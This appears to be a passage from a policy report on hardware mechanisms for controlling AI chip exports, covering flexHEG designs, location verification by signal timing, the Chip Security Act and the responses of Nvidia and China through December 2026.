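Proposals differ on how secure the hardware has to be. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal for stronger governance hardware, held that effective rules depend on assurance that "no credible efforts" could flout them. A year later, Petrie and Aarne set a lower standard, asking only that circumvention not be worthwhile for most actors. They cited the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, saying that surprise inspections had made secret violations harder. It is a poor example, because the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons program for years after joining the convention. The lower standard is still right for export controls, which can succeed by making evasion slow and expensive, but it is harder to defend for a treaty meant to prevent a single catastrophic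 training run.

### What engineers have designed since

Aarne later worked on stronger hardware. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed a family of designs called flexHEG for use in international agreements. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the basic arrangement. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second "guarantee processor", which can certify facts about the chip's work without revealing the work itself and can enforce rules. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret keys inside and can permanently disable the AI chip. The tamper detector is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

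Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because AI companies were planning huge data centers for 2025 to 2030 and might keep using them long afterward. Their own estimates suggested that this would be difficult. They thought retrofitted parts or firmware could arrive two to four years from April 2025 if integration went smoothly. Hardware designed into the chip would not displace older chips in frontier development until late 2028 at the earliest, even if manufacturers started immediately.

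Progress has been slower than that. According to *can hardware save us from software*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 from the Future of Life Institute and another funder, and an early prototype was demonstrated that month. The post also says that the technology was not ready for deployment and that no flexHEG projects were active when it was written. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that checks what a chip is doing by monitoring its power consumption from outside, but this does not show whether an enclosure can keep out an attacker.

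A weaker form of the enclosure might not need a huge budget. Petrie and Aarne guessed that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data centers would take 2 to 10 person-years, within a complete flexHEG program costing $10 million to $100 million. They treated an enclosure that could withstand open attack by a state as a possible separate project, perhaps better suited to governments with classified knowledge of hardware security. O'Gara and colleagues listed protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge.

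In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms by how close they were to use. The ratings most relevant to the CNAS proposal are these:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centers | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Remote attestation using commercial TEEs | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that can resist a state | Requires R&D |
| Counting a chip's operations securely | Requires R&D |
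| Operating licenses enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG verification | Requires R&D |
| Control of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

A mechanism rated "near-term" needs engineering but no fundamental research, while one rated "requires R&D" is plausible but lacks a working prototype. The inspections and registry that the CNAS report treated as support for its mechanisms are therefore closer to use than the mechanisms are. Ansari based the ratings on published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so the ratings could miss unpublished progress inside a company such as Nvidia. They also do not distinguish between Petrie's simple firmware license and a license that would survive an attack by a state.

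## How governments, chip firms and critics responded

BIS has not publicly required on-chip mechanisms based on any of the replies to its October 2023 request for hardware-based controls. By early December 2026, the proposal closest to becoming law was a narrower one from Congress that would require some way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted.

### First reactions and the Clipper chip

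Wired covered the report within three weeks. Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, quoted Fist on a use well beyond export control: allowing developers to deploy a model only if it had scored above a set threshold on a safety evaluation. Fist also compared on-chip verification to the seismometers that detect underground nuclear tests. The comparison shows why treaties need verification, but a seismometer is easier to trust because it can stand outside the country it monitors, whereas an AI chip is held by the party it is supposed to check. Nvidia declined to comment for the article.

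A less encouraging precedent is the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so officials with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could keep the encryption while preventing officials from listening. Each call carried a data field that officials needed to recover the key, but the receiving chip checked this field with a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could try bogus fields until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The government had largely given up on the chip by 1996.

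Blaze's attack on the Clipper chip is more relevant to the CNAS proposal than the warning about back doors that people usually cite Clipper for. He showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the mechanism that gave the government access. A smuggler would similarly try to keep using a chip while defeating its operating license.

### From licenses to locations

CNAS's follow-up paper of December 2024 kept the operating license but made a narrower case for it, centered on smuggling. The original report had also emphasized future rules on AI development.

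In May 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who had worked as a physicist and designed computer chips, was planning a bill on the subject. It would require BIS to write rules for tracking chips after export and for preventing them from booting without a proper license. The second requirement was similar to the operating license in CNAS's report.

On May 15, eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. Before exporting a chip, its maker would have to include technology that verifies the chip's location, according to Reuters (2025). The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose this requirement. It told the Commerce and Defense departments only to assess further mechanisms, so the license check that Foster had proposed as a rule was now, at most, something for officials to study.

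Location verification had political advantages because it addressed smuggling, which news organizations were already documenting, and did not require anyone to switch off a customer's chips. Foster said that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts told Reuters that he was right. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern.

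It is hard to say how much of this goes back to CNAS. Fist, a co-author of the report, explained the tracking method in press coverage of Foster's plan, including TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*. This doesn't show that the report gave Foster the idea. The congressman has designed chips and may have thought of it himself.

"Secure, Governable Chips" proposed tracking chips through ownership records and inspections, and location verification was not central to it. Later in 2024, Aarne and Asher Brass wrote *Location Verification for AI Chips* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

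### How timing locates a chip

The method Fist described was to time a chip's replies to a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *T* milliseconds, the signal spent at most half of that going each way, so

distance ≤ 200 km × *T*/2.

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server.

In the Malaysian smuggling case, a server in Kuala Lumpur could have used this test to rule out China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds through fiber. The shell company could forward a license file to China unnoticed, but forwarding the server's message there would add a delay that the test would detect.

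The test's margin is smaller than in these figures because radio and laser links can carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, which extends the 10-millisecond radius to 1,500 km. A server in Kuala Lumpur could still rule out that a chip was in China, but one in Hanoi, about 150 km from the Chinese border, would need a reply within about one millisecond to do so. That limit includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply.

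Network detours and congestion can also make a chip in an approved data center look farther away than it is, so a slow reply only gives an inspector a reason to visit. A fast reply shows that the chip is nearby, unless someone has extracted its secret key and is using another machine near the server to answer in its place. Location verification therefore needs some of the same hardware security as an operating license.

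The most detailed assessment aimed at officials is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They compared location verification methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were. They favored timing-based checks backed by physical inspections, and considered this combination more robust than the mail-in inspections Fist and Grunewald had proposed in 2023. They judged the cost "feasible but non-trivial", and expected the system to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. But they also thought location verification had significant shortcomings that had received too little attention.

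Location verification cannot detect when a Chinese company rents chips over the internet, because the chips are where the exporter said they would be.

CSET recommended letting companies choose their own method at first, with BIS deciding after a trial period whether to mandate one. A single body would track where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. To avoid conflicts of interest, a third party certified by BIS would run the servers. This would cost more than letting each chip maker check its own customers, but chip makers have a financial incentive not to report their customers.

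### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill became more flexible on its way through Congress. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, Commerce would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to make it possible, "to the maximum extent practicable", to verify reliably whether someone had illegally diverted the chip.

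This mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and despite its name it need not be on the chip. Periodic audits at the buyer's site are also permitted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as the ways to comply. The strictest of these would require a chip to signal its location when it comes online.

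Rehman objected that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so owners could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training and presented the post as a quick reading of the bill, but the objection is sound. In the Malaysian case, an audit on a known date could have found a problem only after the chips had left, and even then the company would have had time to prepare an excuse. Commerce could fix this by choosing random inspections or timing checks when it writes the rule.

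The bill also limits Commerce to "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". That seems to exclude the tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware in the CNAS report, which firms have not yet built. The bill's one-year deadline is also shorter than the 18 months that CNAS gives as its best case for engineering that hardware. The initial requirement will therefore probably rely on software, inspections and the security that chips already have.

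By December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the bill into the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defense bill that Congress has passed every year for over half a century. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed Politico's report that he had signaled his support on December 3. The final text was still to come and could differ from the March version. If the president signs the bill by the end of December with the one-year deadline intact, Commerce will have until the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

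The sponsors argue that export controls cannot preserve an American lead if smugglers can get around them. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

The rest of the package departs from CNAS's aim of rewarding secure chips with access to more markets. An accompanying measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress is combining chip tracking with a stricter ban, so firms would have to comply but would have less to gain from doing more than the law requires.

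### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has objected most strongly in public to remote shutdown. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and cited the Clipper chip as a lesson. He also rejected comparisons with the remote locate and wipe features on phones, because those are optional software that the user controls.

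This is a serious objection to operating licenses, especially if one stolen signing key could affect every chip. It also weakens CNAS's comparison with the iPhone, because an anti-theft feature serves the owner while a license serves the regulator. The objection is weaker against location verification, which can report a missing chip without being able to disable it.

Nvidia then built its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips across data centers. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the tool as using server data and communication delays, so it appears to rely partly on the same timing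 principle.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reported that the tool covered more than 100,000 data center chips and that its records feed BIS audits. Nvidia has sold millions of such chips, so the tool still covers only a small part of the installed base. But it is no longer optional for these customers, and Reber had distinguished phone tracking from government-mandated controls partly because phone tracking is optional.

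The timing suggests pressure from Washington. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before Congress the next day, and lawmakers wanted to know how the company's most advanced chips had reached China. In May 2025, when lawmakers were preparing the Chip Security Act, Huang had said there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

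In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) described Fleet Intelligence as technology to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. The last point is fair, since Nvidia can require a customer to install software but cannot search a warehouse or prosecute a shell company.

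The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, took a harder line. In March 2026 it opposed the Chip Security Act, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also wanted proof that the technology worked at global scale before any mandate. Some testing is reasonable, but nobody can test a system at that scale without first deploying it widely, so CSET's trial period looks better than waiting.

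Foster gave a different account of what Nvidia believed. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had privately said of the bill's technical measures, "yeah, of course we can do this." As Newsroom America noted, they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster is also a cosponsor of the bill, but his account is plausible because Nvidia had by then released software that could show which country a chip was in. The association may still be right about some members, since a smaller chip maker may find the same requirement harder to meet.

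Foster said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year requiring licenses to operate advanced chips, a part of his original plan that the Chip Security Act had left out. Nvidia's objections to kill switches would apply much more directly to this bill than to the Act.

### China's objections

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The agency cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and Reber published his blog post within a week.

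Beijing had other reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, including its wish to build up Chinese suppliers, so it is hard to believe that its security complaint was entirely sincere. The complaint is still a problem for the CNAS proposal, which relied partly on sales to China to motivate chip firms. If Chinese buyers refuse chips with governance mechanisms, or their government tells them to, firms will have much less incentive to add those mechanisms.

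### Outcomes by December 2026

In the table, "none public" does not rule out unannounced work by companies or agencies. Some entries describe related developments that the CNAS report did not necessarily cause.

| CNAS proposal | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Recommendations** | |
| Executive order creating a NIST working group | None public |
| Advance export market commitments | None public; Congress was preparing a stricter ban on sales to China |
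| NIST support for outside research, standards and reference designs | No public standard or reference design; private funders had supported flexHEG research |
| Export permissions based on security features, with paid attacks and a public prize | The Chip Security Act would require a security mechanism for exports, but audits could satisfy it; no public government prize |
| Cooperation with allied governments | No public agreement on chip mechanisms; a separate bill would press allies to align controls on chipmaking equipment |
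| Early development by chip firms | Nvidia had released Fleet Intelligence and required it for neoclouds outside the United States |
| **Rollout stages** | |
| Firmware with an early operating license | No public deployment; Foster planned a bill requiring operating licenses |
| Tamper-evident AI chips | None public |
| Tamper-proof AI chips | None public; research designs only |
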